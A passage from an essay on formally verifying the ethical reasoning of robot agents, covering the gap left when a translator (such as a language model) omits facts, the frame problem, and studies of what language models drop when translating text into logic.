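A missing fact can also prevent the ethical ranking from running at all. In another of the 2013 scenarios, an aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail, with a manned aircraft crossing the runway ahead. The agent has this belief rule, where the tilde is default negation:

```
B all_well :- ~B brakesCompleteFailure
```

When the agent receives a report of the failure, its routine plans stop applying and the planner returns three emergency routes. The agent turns left, which risks damage to itself and the runway lights but avoids the other aircraft and a member of staff standing on the right. If no report of the failure arrives, the agent concludes that nothing is wrong and continues with its take-off route. It never requests alternatives from the planner, so it has no options to compare ethically.

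### Every combination of inputs

The most thorough check in the series is by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used two small humanoid robots. One played a human who might walk towards a dangerous object. The other simulated its own possible tasks, such as stepping into the human's path, and compared them under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: protect humans, obey orders, protect yourself. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws as a familiar test code and did not recommend them.

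The proofs cover only the module that picks between tasks. For each pair of tasks, the checker supplied every possible result of three comparisons: which task keeps the human further from danger, which gets the robot nearer its objective, and which keeps the robot further from danger. Each comparison could favour either task or end in a tie. The checker also varied whether the agent believed that danger was close. One proved property means, in effect, that the robot picks a task that serves an order less well only when the alternative would put the human in more danger.

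With two tasks, each proof covered 1,192 states and took under a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week. They then added assumptions that ruled out inconsistent comparisons, such as A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. This cut the model to 1,708,076 states, and the proofs took 64 to 76 hours.

Bremner and colleagues describe the method as agnostic about how the real world behaves, since it establishes how the agent acts on any information it might receive. The proof therefore holds even if the translator asserts something false or leaves out a fact, provided the resulting belief base fits the assumptions, because the checker has already tried every such belief base.

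The proof cannot detect when the translator leaves out a fact. The warehouse robot's belief base is the same whether aisle 4 is empty or the translator has left out a cleaner who is there, so the checker treats both situations as one case and approves the decision to lower the pallet. More computing time wouldn't help, because the two situations differ only outside the program.

The humanoid robot has the same weakness at an earlier stage. It generates plans to intercept the human only once it believes they are needed, and it forms that belief from how close the human comes to danger in its simulation. If the robot fails to detect the human, it never forms the belief and considers no interception. The decision module then chooses correctly, but only among tasks that don't take the human into account.

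Bremner and colleagues also discuss checking assumptions while the system is running. A monitor can compare the environment's behaviour with the proof's assumptions and react when they differ. That would work for inconsistent comparisons, because the inconsistency appears in the data the agent receives. But if person_near fails to arrive when a person is near, the agent's data doesn't reveal the failure, so the monitor would need its own camera or another independent source.

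### Vacuous truth and vacuity checking

In logic, a statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and is then called vacuously true. "If a person is near, the robot waits" is vacuously true when the warehouse is empty, which is harmless. A theorem about beliefs, such as "if the robot believes a person is near, it waits", is also vacuously true when the cleaner is behind the cart and the translator has left her out of the robot's beliefs. An idle rule is one that the agent satisfies vacuously in a case where the condition should have been met.

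The printed formula for the hole is a small example of how easily this happens. Its first box covers only the part in brackets, so read strictly, the formula applies only if the robot believes at every moment, including the first, that human 1 is in danger. Dennis and colleagues note that the humans must move at least once before the robot can tell that they are in danger. The condition is therefore never met, and the formula would be true even if the robot stood still. Judging by the surrounding discussion and the correctly bracketed theorems of 2013, they almost certainly meant something stronger, but a checker given the formula as printed would report success.

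Vacuity checking is a way of catching such cases. The engineer asks whether the condition can ever be true in the model. The simplest method is to have the checker try to prove the opposite, here that the robot never believes a person is near:

```
□¬B(person_near)
```

If the checker proves that the trigger can never fire in the model, the original proof guarantees nothing. Otherwise, it produces a run in which the trigger fires. This check can find a misspelled predicate, a condition that contradicts itself, or a rule triggered by person_near in a model that only ever supplies human_present.

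A pass means only that the trigger fires somewhere in the model. In the approach that Bremner and colleagues follow, engineers take the list of inputs from the agent's program and let the checker generate every combination. So every trigger fact that comes directly from outside will fire somewhere, even if the translator has no predicate for a person.

A more useful version would build the model from the translator's list of predicates. A rule that depends on a fact the translator can never write would then show up as vacuous. This would catch missing predicates and mismatched names, but not a translator that has person_near on its list and doesn't assert it when the text mentions a dripping mop. The rule would not show up as vacuous in that case, because its trigger can fire in the model and often does in use, even though it fails to fire in one particular aisle.

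### The smart home that would not evacuate

Formal checks are better at finding a bad rule than a missing fact. Dennis and Fisher describe a home-control agent that did not evacuate the house during a fire at night, even though it had all the relevant facts.

The agent could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. In its model, turning on the lights lets people see, people who can see will leave when told to evacuate, and people who leave are safe. Safety had a value of +10 and having the lights on had a value of −1, because they use electricity. Doing both therefore had a total value of +9.

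The agent followed a version of the principle of double effect with a condition that nothing bad may be the means to something good. People could not get out in the dark, so evacuating them required the lights to be on. The lights had a negative value, which made them a bad means to a good end, so the agent ruled the evacuation impermissible. The developers had not fully understood what the condition implied, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people asked to approve the rules would have missed it too.

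To fix this, Dennis and Fisher are moving towards rules that treat electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on. Electricity use would then be outside the chain that leads to safety and would no longer block the evacuation.

The researchers had tried to verify that the home always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. This check can expose a fault in the rules that prevents evacuation at night, because the checker reaches the state with fire, darkness and no evacuation. If the rules are repaired but the smoke detector's message is never turned into the fact "fire", the agent detects no danger and leaves everyone in bed. The property that it evacuates whenever "fire" holds is still true, and no state in the model shows the error.

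Dennis and Fisher sort the properties worth proving into two kinds. The first shows that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, for instance that it always chooses the least bad option. The second checks specific scenarios, such as the fire, to test whether the designers picked the right rules. Neither kind shows whether the facts reaching the agent are complete.

### What the authors claim

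The group is mostly open about this limit, although its wording has varied. The 2013 paper concludes that the agent will "always make the most ethical choices", which is more than its theorems establish. The abstract of the 2016 paper adds the qualification that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". In slides for a workshop on autonomous vehicles and systems, Fisher (2015) explained that verifying the agent covers "what it tries to do" and why, but not what the system does. Bremner and colleagues also accept that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons.

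In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik quote Ronald Arkin's team, who worked on military robots and called it a major assumption that accurate target discrimination was possible "despite the fog of war". They observe that the rest of machine ethics relies on a similar assumption, seldom stated, that complex and sometimes subtle information is available to the ethical reasoner. They call for research on "ethical situation awareness". In 2023, Dennis's slides still listed how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning as an open question.

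The proofs are still useful despite these admissions. If a verified robot harms someone, an investigator can set aside a class of explanations, such as a bug in how the program ranks its options, and look at what the robot believed. Without the proof, the investigator would have to check both.

### The theorem that would protect the cleaner

The missing part of the guarantee can be written using "near" to mean that a person is under the load, whatever the robot believes, and "lowers" to mean that the robot lowers the forks.

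```
Proved:   □(B(person_near) → ¬lowers)
Missing:  □(near → B(person_near))
Wanted:   □(near → ¬lowers)
```

The first two lines together imply the third. In the grid world the missing line was true by construction. In a system with a language model it becomes a claim about the translator. If w is a situation, report(w) is the text describing it, and T is the translator, the claim is:

```
For every situation w: if near(w), then person_near ∈ T(report(w))
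```

The claim fails if the fact is lost anywhere between the scene and the translator's output. The fact must also still be current when the forks move. A rule that requires proof of absence needs a different claim, that the translator asserts clear(aisle4) only when nobody is in the aisle.

AJPF's language has most of what an engineer would need to write this. Besides B for beliefs, it has an operator P for facts that an observer of the environment could perceive, whether or not the agent believes them. An engineer could build a model in which a person is either present or absent and the reporting step either includes that fact or omits it. The checker would refute the "wanted" line with a run in which the person is present, the report omits her and the forks come down. The papers discussed here do not model a faulty reporter in this way.

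An engineer who gave the dropped report a probability could use PRISM to calculate how often the robot would hurt someone. For the simple warehouse rule the answer fits on one line. Let p be the share of lifts with a person under the load, and let R be recall for person_near. Because the proof rules out lowering the forks when the robot believes a person is near, harm requires both a person and a missed fact:

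```
chance of lowering onto a person ≤ p × (1 − R)
```

For the thousand lifts in the warehouse example, the limit is again one unprotected person. The proof establishes the inequality, but testers still have to measure R. They cannot check every possible report, because there is no finite list of the reports people might write, so they have to sample reports and count the misses. The result applies only to reports like the ones they sampled. Recall measured on reports that mention people outright would not predict recall on reports like the one about aisle 4, where the only sign of the cleaner was a wet mop.

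## The frame problem and the judgement of what is relevant

The report on aisle 4 mentioned a dripping mop and a humming charger. To protect the cleaner, the translator would have had to treat the mop as a sign of a person and ignore the charger, and no rule in the system covers that choice. Philosophers call the difficulty of making such choices the "frame problem". They took the term from AI researchers, who used it for the narrower problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged. The narrower problem has workable solutions, which also show how a cleaner who arrives late can be missing from the belief base. There is no agreed solution to the wider problem of how a system finds what is relevant without examining everything.

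### Stating what an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the narrow frame problem in 1969. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, object A is red and stands in a house. Under one formula, painting an object gives it the new colour, and under another, moving it gives it the new position. Somebody paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is blue and in the garden, but in classical logic only its position follows, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

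The obvious fix is to add frame axioms, which state what each action doesn't change. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position. The number of axioms grows with the number of actions times the number of properties, and nearly all of them are trivial. Researchers wanted to replace them with one general rule, the common-sense law of inertia, under which an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because the rule's exceptions are open-ended (moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour) and in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore turned to logics in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. The default negation in the robot's plans is related to these logics.

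Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried these logics on a very short story, now usually called the Yale shooting problem after their university. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots him. The version of inertia they tested counts it as an abnormality whenever an event makes a fact stop being true, and it accepts only interpretations with no unnecessary abnormalities. Two interpretations pass:

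```
Intended:    the gun stays loaded during the wait, and the man dies.
             Only abnormality: the shot ends his being alive.
Unintended:  the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and the man lives.
             Only abnormality: the wait ends the gun's being loaded.
```

The one abnormality in each cannot be removed, so the logic supports only what is true in both. All it supports about the man's fate is that he ends up alive or dead.

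The aisle 4 case has the same structure. A cleaner walking in corresponds to loading the gun, and lowering the pallet corresponds to the shot. In one interpretation she is still there after the wait and gets hurt, while in the other she leaves during the wait, for no stated reason, and is unhurt. A robot that predicted the results of its actions this way could not derive that lowering the pallet would injure her.

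Hanks and McDermott traced the trouble to the order of events. The intended reading comes from working forward in time and putting off each abnormality as long as possible, and the published logics could not express that preference. They also thought the preference suited only stories that cover a short time. If several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

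Raymond Reiter, who formulated the closed-world assumption, published a solution in 1991 that stays within classical logic. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, derive it in steps, which look like this for person_near in a building with one cleaner:

1. List every action that makes the predicate true and every action that makes it false. Here, the cleaner's entering the aisle makes it true and her leaving makes it false.
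2. Assume that the lists are complete, so that if person_near has changed, one of the listed actions changed it.
3. Combine the lists into a single formula, the successor state axiom:

```
person_near after action a
    if and only if
a = enter(aisle4)  or  (person_near before a  and  a ≠ leave(aisle4))
```

Brachman and Levesque put the number of frame axioms at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F changeable predicates. A robot with 20 actions and 40 predicates would need about 1,600. Reiter's method needs 40 successor state axioms, plus one axiom per action stating when it is possible and a few that keep the names of actions distinct.

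The saving depends on the completeness assumption in step 2. Brachman and Levesque also list the limitations of this version of the framework, including that it covers only known actions, with "no hidden exogenous actions".

### The cleaner who walks in late

A cleaner's unseen entry into an aisle is a hidden exogenous action. Suppose the first scan, at 9.00, correctly finds aisle 4 empty. The robot drives off, collects a pallet and returns at 9.05. A cleaner walked in at 9.03, but no camera or message recorded it. If an engineer applies the successor state axiom to the robot's log (drive, lift, drive), it follows that nobody is near, since nobody was near at 9.00 and no logged action is an entry. The starting fact was true and every step is valid, but the conclusion is false because the log omits the cleaner's entry.

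Many BDI agents get the same result without any axiom, because a belief base keeps its contents until something changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach as the "sleeping dog" strategy, a name it credits to Drew McDermott. The agent updates the parts of its stored description that the action obviously affected and leaves the rest alone. This takes little computation and is usually right, but it doesn't prompt the agent to recheck what it left alone.

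A rule that demands proof of absence doesn't help unless the proof has a time limit. The translator correctly asserts clear(aisle4) at 9.00, and inertia carries the statement forward to 9.05, when someone has arrived and it is no longer true. The late arrival causes an omission under a rule about person_near and a false assertion under a rule about clear(aisle4), and the pallet comes down in both cases.

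How short the time limit should be depends on how quickly the fact is likely to change. Suppose people enter the aisle at random moments, once an hour on average. The chance that somebody has entered within t minutes of the scan is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is about 0.3% after ten seconds, 8% after five minutes and 22% after fifteen minutes. These are upper limits on the chance that someone new is there, because some people will have left again. Under the assumption of inertia, all three chances would be zero.

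Inertia is a good assumption for the paint tins because the stock system logs their movements. The general defence of inertia is that most things stay the same when something happens. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked this defence in 1987 with a made-up predicate. Any particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes an astronomical number of facts. Whether "most things" stay the same therefore depends on which predicates one counts. The designer of a warehouse robot has the same problem with ordinary predicates. She has to ask how fast each one changes and who would report the change, and person_near changes quickly and is poorly reported.

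### Three robots and a bomb

The wide problem owes much of its fame to a story the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells in *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot, R1, has a spare battery in a room with a time bomb, both on the same wagon. R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it, and acts at once, bringing the bomb out too.

The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of an action before taking it. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. So they build a third, R2D1, which labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

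R1 had the bomb's location in its memory but did not conclude that the bomb would move when the wagon did. The mop in aisle 4 is a similar case, because the written report mentioned it but the system did not infer that a cleaner was there. However, an extra rule could have used the fact in R1's memory, whereas the mop appeared only in the written report, so only the translator could have made the inference.

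The other two robots also have counterparts. An engineer could instruct the translator to write down everything that the report implies. The list would include the facts that the charger is drawing current, the tins have lids, the cart has wheels, and the open door lets in air. It would also include a person near the cart, if the translator got that far before the robot had to act. Instructing the translator to assess every implication for relevance first would make the list longer.

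More knowledge would not have saved R1D1. A walking encyclopedia, Dennett writes, "will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs". He grants R1D1 perfect knowledge of how probable every detectable effect is. R1D1 then knows, among countless other things, that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there are no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. The last one matters, but R1D1 still has to pick it out from all the others.

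Fodor drew a more pessimistic conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his worry with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot must update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the room temperature or the position of the teapot. If a spoon was in the cup, though, the spoon has moved as well. The robot has to know when it has checked enough, which Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

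What is relevant for the robot to check depends on its task. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that this leads to a regress, because the robot can recognise its context only by picking out relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Fodor drew a comparison with science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere and no one can set a limit in advance. He held that the same is true of deciding what to believe about the effects of an action.

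Critics reply that people make mistakes too. A novice chess player can have all the information needed to foresee losing a queen and still miss it. Theories of bounded rationality accept this and describe how to reason well with limited time and memory, when stopping early is often sensible but sometimes an error. Fodor answered that this justifies limiting what one considers but doesn't explain where to set the limit. Search engines don't settle the matter either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to think of searching for them together.

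For a warehouse, the reply about human mistakes largely works, since the robot only has to notice people about as well as a careful driver does, and people already meet that standard. Fodor's answer is still a problem for anyone who has to approve the robot as safe, because if nobody can say where the boundary lies, they can't list the cases that fall outside it.

### Which features belong in a moral description

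Moral philosophers ran into a similar difficulty. Kantian ethics tests an agent's maxim, the principle on which she acts, by asking whether it could hold for everyone. The result depends on which features of the act the maxim mentions. "I will lower this pallet so as to finish on time" passes, while "I will lower this pallet onto a person so as to finish on time" does not. Both maxims can describe the same movement of the forks, so something has to select the features before the test can begin.

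Barbara Herman, a Kant scholar, proposed in 1985 that agents use rules of moral salience to pick out the relevant features of a situation. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, explains that each rule has the form "x is morally salient", where x is something like lying, stealing or helping another person. The rules bring a feature to the agent's attention, so that it enters the maxim and the test can run, but they give no verdict. On Herman's account, a feature is salient because it bears on Kant's requirement to treat humanity always as an end. In a hybrid agent, the translator does the job Herman gives to these rules.

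Tsu objects that the rules must be finite, since a human mind has to hold them, while the features that can matter morally are potentially infinite. No plausible list would include yellow shoelaces or Tuesdays, which normally have no moral importance. But wearing yellow shoelaces matters if you have promised your girlfriend to wear them on a date, and acting on a Tuesday matters if it is the day of the funeral of a friend who died saving your life.

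Herman could reply that only the promise matters and the laces merely seem to. Tsu finds it odd to suppose that someone could take a promise seriously and see no importance in what she promised. A better reply is that commitment to the rule about promises includes being alert to whatever one has promised, so that a single rule covers laces, Tuesdays and everything else. Tsu answers with the example of a man who is exhausted after a long day and doesn't notice the laces. When his girlfriend reminds him, he changes them at once, so he was committed to the rule all along, even though he hadn't noticed the laces.

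The tired man is a human example of an idle rule. He has the right principle and applies it as soon as he becomes aware of the fact, but until then he acts as if he had no such principle. The example only partly works as an argument against Herman. It gives good grounds for thinking that rules of salience are not enough, but doesn't settle whether people could manage without them. The appeal to infinity is also weaker than it looks, because a general rule with a variable in it ("whatever you have promised matters") covers infinitely many cases.

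Drawing on John McDowell, Tsu thinks people can manage without such rules. On this view, called particularism, moral perception is a sensitivity that people have through a shared way of living, and no set of rules governs it. Tsu counts Lawrence Blum among its supporters. Particularism can explain how someone sees the importance of yellow laces without ever having had a rule about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes the claim that morally relevant considerations can't be codified as a prominent position.

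Generalists, who oppose particularism, argue that a skill with no rules behind it is mysterious. Frank Jackson, Michael Smith and Philip Pettit hold that people could not be competent with moral concepts unless those concepts followed a pattern, and a pattern can be written as rules. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that without a finite, manageable set of rules, practical wisdom would be an illusion. Andy Clark says that people need rules to solve moral problems together. Tsu accepts this but treats Clark's rules as summaries, too weak to threaten particularism. An engineer would also object that people can read and check rules in advance but can only test a sensitivity on examples.

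Cognitive science has often treated thinking as the manipulation of representations by rules that could be written as a computer program, and the frame problem is a difficulty for that view. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue that the lessons of the frame problem favour the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot capture all of morality and that people don't need such principles to master it.

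The second claim follows more easily than the first. If people pick out what matters without running through rules, then mastering morality doesn't require a complete rulebook, though one might still exist. Nobody in the aisle 4 case disputes the rule "Never lower a load onto a person." That rule might have no exceptions and still be hard to apply, because applying it requires noticing the person.

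### The argument from a finite list

Designers of hybrid agents can reply to Fodor and the particularists that the verified rules already determine what is relevant. If the rules use 40 predicates, nothing else can affect a decision, so the agent doesn't have to work out what matters in the world at large. The translator can answer 40 yes-or-no questions about each report, such as whether a person is near. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the criticism that AI's early successes came in narrow domains such as chess, where the set of potentially relevant statements is fixed in advance. The designers are in effect claiming that the rules turn the warehouse into such a domain.

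This is partly right. R2D1 had to sort through endless implications, whereas a translator with a question can look for the evidence that bears on it. To answer "is anyone near the pallet?", it doesn't have to consider the colour of the walls. A designer who lets the translator summarise the scene freely, as in aisle 4, gives up that advantage.

The list limits the questions but not the evidence that could bear on them. A dripping mop suggests that a person is nearby, and so does a steaming cup on a shelf, a jacket over a rail or a radio playing. Aisle lights that have just come on also suggest a person, but only to a reader who knows that a motion sensor controls them. A dry mop in its wrapper, on sale next to the paint, does not suggest that anyone is there. Deciding whether person_near is true means weighing evidence for a belief, and Fodor argued that anything might turn out to be relevant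 to that.

Nobody can write down all the links between details and predicates beforehand. With 30 details in a report and a vocabulary of 40 predicates, there are 30 × 40 = 1,200 pairings of a detail with a predicate, and an engineer could go through those. But some details, such as the lights and the motion sensor, only matter together. Thirty details form 435 pairs, or 17,400 pairings with a predicate, and there are more than a billion combinations of all sizes. The next report will also contain details that nobody has listed.

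Unstated exceptions are a separate problem. Dennett quotes McCarthy's account of a man who hears the puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river in a two-seat boat. The man proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the puzzler rules out bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and when he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy argues that no statement of the puzzle can exclude everything that might interfere, and that a sensible listener doesn't need it to.

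The robot's rule against lowering a load when person_near holds can fail in the same way. Suppose a pallet is sliding off the forks above the cleaner's shoulder, and the safest course is to bring it down quickly on her far side. The translator has correctly asserted person_near. The rule forbids lowering, as the engineers verified, so the robot sounds its horn and waits while the load slips. The belief base contains every fact the rules use, but it has no predicate for a slipping load because nobody thought of one. Adding that predicate would fix this case but not others that nobody has anticipated.

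A designer could end the list with a catch-all predicate such as unusual_danger, and a rule that the robot must stop and call a supervisor when the predicate holds. This is probably worth doing, because the predicate can cover every exception, including those nobody has imagined. But it also removes most of the proof's content, since a theorem that the robot always stops when unusual_danger holds leaves the translator to decide what counts as an unusual danger. The more general a predicate is, the more ethical judgement the translator has to make before the verified part begins.

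### What a language model changes

These gaps would matter much less if the translator were good at noticing things, and there is a reasonable case that a language model is. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, reports Dreyfus's diagnosis that the frame problem comes in part from assuming that intelligent behaviour works through representations. The classic version of the problem concerns programs that store sentences and need rules for searching them. A language model takes in the whole report at once and has no list of relevance rules to run through, so it is unlikely to fail the way R1D1 did. It has also learned from an enormous amount of text by people who know that a wet mop suggests something a shrink-wrapped one doesn't. In that respect it is closer to McDowell's perceiver than to Herman's, although learning from text falls far short of sharing a way of life.

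A defender can add that nobody needs a theory of relevance to use a system that judges relevance correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that classical AI escapes the philosophers' objections to the extent that it aims only to produce useful programs. On this view, a model is good enough for the warehouse if it notices the cleaner as often as a good human reader would.

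The opposing argument is that the frame problem has moved into the translator, where it is harder to see. Some philosophers have argued that it arises for neural networks as well as for programs that manipulate sentences. Even if they are wrong, good average performance doesn't show which relevant facts a model will miss. A model's way of selecting facts can't be inspected for gaps as a written relevance rule can.

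Dennett's encyclopedia is a more practical worry, because a model may well know that dripping mops have owners and still leave out person_near if it is instructed to translate only what the report states. ChatBDI's nearest-match method is even less likely to use that knowledge, since a sentence about a dripping mop is presumably closer in meaning to a statement about wet floors than to one about people.

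Dennett also discusses older proposals, Marvin Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts", which gave a program a set of typical situations to expect. Such programs did well when the world matched those situations and recovered badly when it didn't. A language model has learned far more patterns than anyone wrote by hand, so the comparison is only partly fair. But a rule about people under pallets matters most when somebody is where people normally aren't, and a reader that relies on what is typical has the least to guide it in that situation.

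People get by with imperfect foresight partly because they keep checking how things are going. Dennett suggests this is why their sloppy planning seldom leaves them stuck. A forklift driver who overlooked the mop might still hear a cough, but a translator that reads one report once has no later chance to catch what it missed.

A language model may well be good at judging everyday relevance, and the hybrid design may waste much of that skill. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same 100 reports twice, all with indirect signs of a person. The first time, they would ask whether somebody is probably near. The second time, they would ask only for a translation into logical facts. If the model answers yes to 95 and asserts person_near in 60 (invented figures), most of the omissions come from the way the task was set, and asking the question outright would recover 35 of the 40. If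 it scores 60 both times, it doesn't see the connection in the other 40, and rewording the translation instructions is unlikely to help much.

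## Experiments on what language models drop when they translate or summarise

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) ran something close to that two-way test, but on logic puzzles rather than warehouse reports. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, they gave language models the same puzzles under two sets of instructions. Under one, the model reasoned in ordinary language and gave an answer. Under the other, it only translated the puzzle into logic, and a solver (a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas) produced the answer. One puzzle set, ProofWriter, uses short statements such as "Bob is big" and "All green people are furry". GPT-5-nano, a small model, got 98.8% of the ProofWriter puzzles right when it reasoned in ordinary language and 45.0% when it translated them for the solver.

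The small model could evidently read the puzzles, so it lost points in translating them. It is unclear how much of the loss came from missing content, because the experimenters picked an answer at random whenever the solver couldn't read the formulas. The full-sized GPT-5 scored 98.6% and 98.7%, so a large model apparently loses very little when every fact has its own plain sentence. The report on aisle 4 is not written that way. Most of the evidence about omission comes from harder texts, or from studies that examined the errors behind the scores.

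### Which translation errors researchers count

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro in December 2023 on puzzles from PrOntoQA, which generates made-up worlds where, for example, negative numbers are brown. They sorted the models' mistakes into syntactic errors, which stop the reasoning program from reading the formulas, and semantic errors, which leave formulas that the program can read but that give a wrong answer.

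McGinness and Baumgartner divide semantic errors by what it takes to repair them. A program can repair a shallow error without the original text, as when the model writes brown(negative) instead of writing that every negative number is brown. Repairing a deep error requires the original text. In one of their examples, the puzzle includes the rule that no integer is fruity, but the model writes that everything fruity is an integer. Nobody could recognise this mistake from the formula alone.

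| Errors per 100 puzzles | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 12.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5, with one worked example | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, with one worked example | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini-Pro, instructions only | 18.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini-Pro, with one worked example | 16.7 | 27.7 |

These counts exclude almost all omissions. The checking program tests whether each formula the model wrote follows from the original puzzle. McGinness and Baumgartner considered also testing whether everything in the puzzle follows from the model's formulas, but decided against it because a translation can lack some formulas and still answer the question. Their definition of a semantic error would cover a dropped formula that changes the answer, but the checker tests only the formulas the model wrote, so all four statements about aisle 4 would pass.

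Another part of the same study does show the effect of missing formulas. McGinness and Baumgartner took 440 puzzles that had come out wrong, applied automatic corrections, and solved them again under two kinds of logic. With the fullest corrections, classical logic reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.80, while closed-world reasoning reached 0.81 and 0.85. They attribute the gap in precision to rules that were still missing, which led the closed-world program to negative conclusions such as that Tom is not a cat, much as the robot treated aisle 4 as empty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to closed-world reasoning, since the 440 puzzles appear to be ones that a closed-world program had already got wrong.

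Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, come closer to measuring omission. They fine-tuned four small models (three to four billion parameters) to write a list of predicates and then write formulas with them. Two measures compare the list with the formulas:

```
coverage = (predicates in both the list and the formulas) / (predicates in the formulas)
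usage    = (predicates in both the list and the formulas) / (predicates in the list)
```

Thatikonda and colleagues liken coverage to recall and usage to precision. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written puzzles in more natural English, coverage ranged from 76% to 88% across the four models, and from 78% to 92% when the model wrote the list and the formulas in separate steps. On ProverQA, which the models had not trained on, it ranged from 46% to 74%, and from 62% to 78% with separate steps. In the worst case, about half of the predicates in a model's formulas were missing from its own list. A translator that makes this kind of error can easily write human_present when the rule checks person_near.

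Neither measure is calculated from the source text. Suppose that for aisle 4 the translator lists the predicates `in`, `running` and `open`, and uses all three. Coverage and usage are both 100%, even though the cleaner appears in neither the list nor the formulas. If the list also included `person_near` and no formula used it, usage would fall to 75%. That would at least hint that the model considered people and asserted nothing about them, but usage would also be 75% if the aisle were empty.

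The study judges whether the formulas capture the meaning by checking the final answer. With separate steps, the prover could read the formulas that Gemma-3-4B wrote for 70.0% of the FOLIO puzzles, but only 40.9% of the puzzles were answered correctly, so about 29% had readable formulas and a wrong answer. Thatikonda and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully address whether the formulas capture the intended meaning.

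### Wrong answers and "uncertain" answers in LINC

An older study, *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), gives the best evidence of which direction translation errors tend to go. It had a language model translate FOLIO puzzles into first-order logic and passed the translations to a theorem prover. Each puzzle ends with a proposed conclusion, and the right answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". The system translated each puzzle ten times and chose the most common answer. For comparison, the same model also answered by chain of thought, writing out its reasoning in words first.

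GPT-4 solved 72.5% of 182 puzzles by translation (LINC) and 75.3% by reasoning in words (chain of thought), a difference that was not statistically significant. The two methods made quite different errors, though. LINC answered "uncertain" 57% of the time, against 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, against 81%. But it solved only 60% of the puzzles whose correct answer was "true" or "false", against 75%.

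Those figures are enough to work out where each method lost its marks:

| GPT-4 on 182 FOLIO puzzles | LINC | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "uncertain" | about 23% (41 puzzles) | about 14% (25 puzzles) |
| Wrongly "true" or "false" | about 3% (5 puzzles) | about 11% (20 puzzles) |
| No usable output | about 2% (4 puzzles) | none |

LINC wrongly answered "uncertain" roughly eight times as often as it wrongly answered "true" or "false". Olausson and colleagues attribute this to the translation losing information but rarely adding any. If the proof needs a lost statement, the prover can't reach the conclusion and returns "uncertain".

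One of their examples is a small idle rule. The premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. GPT-4 translated them like this:

```
all x. all y. (Person(x) & Reads(x, y) & Book(y) -> Gains(x, Knowledge))
Reads(Harry, Walden)
```

The prover could not conclude that Harry gains knowledge. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to the missing fact Person(Harry), which the text implies but doesn't state. The formulas also lack Book(Walden), which the text states. The rule needed both facts, so the prover still couldn't have applied it if only one had been added.

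In another example, the model translated the fact into a form the prover couldn't use. It turned "Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician" into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician, so the prover could not conclude that he was German. Not all of the 41 mistaken "uncertain" answers are therefore plain omissions, but in each one something the text supplied never reached the prover in a usable form.

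A classical prover at least returns "uncertain", which a cautious designer can treat as a warning. LINC's characteristic error is therefore fairly harmless in a puzzle but dangerous in an agent that uses default negation, which treats whatever can't be proved as false.

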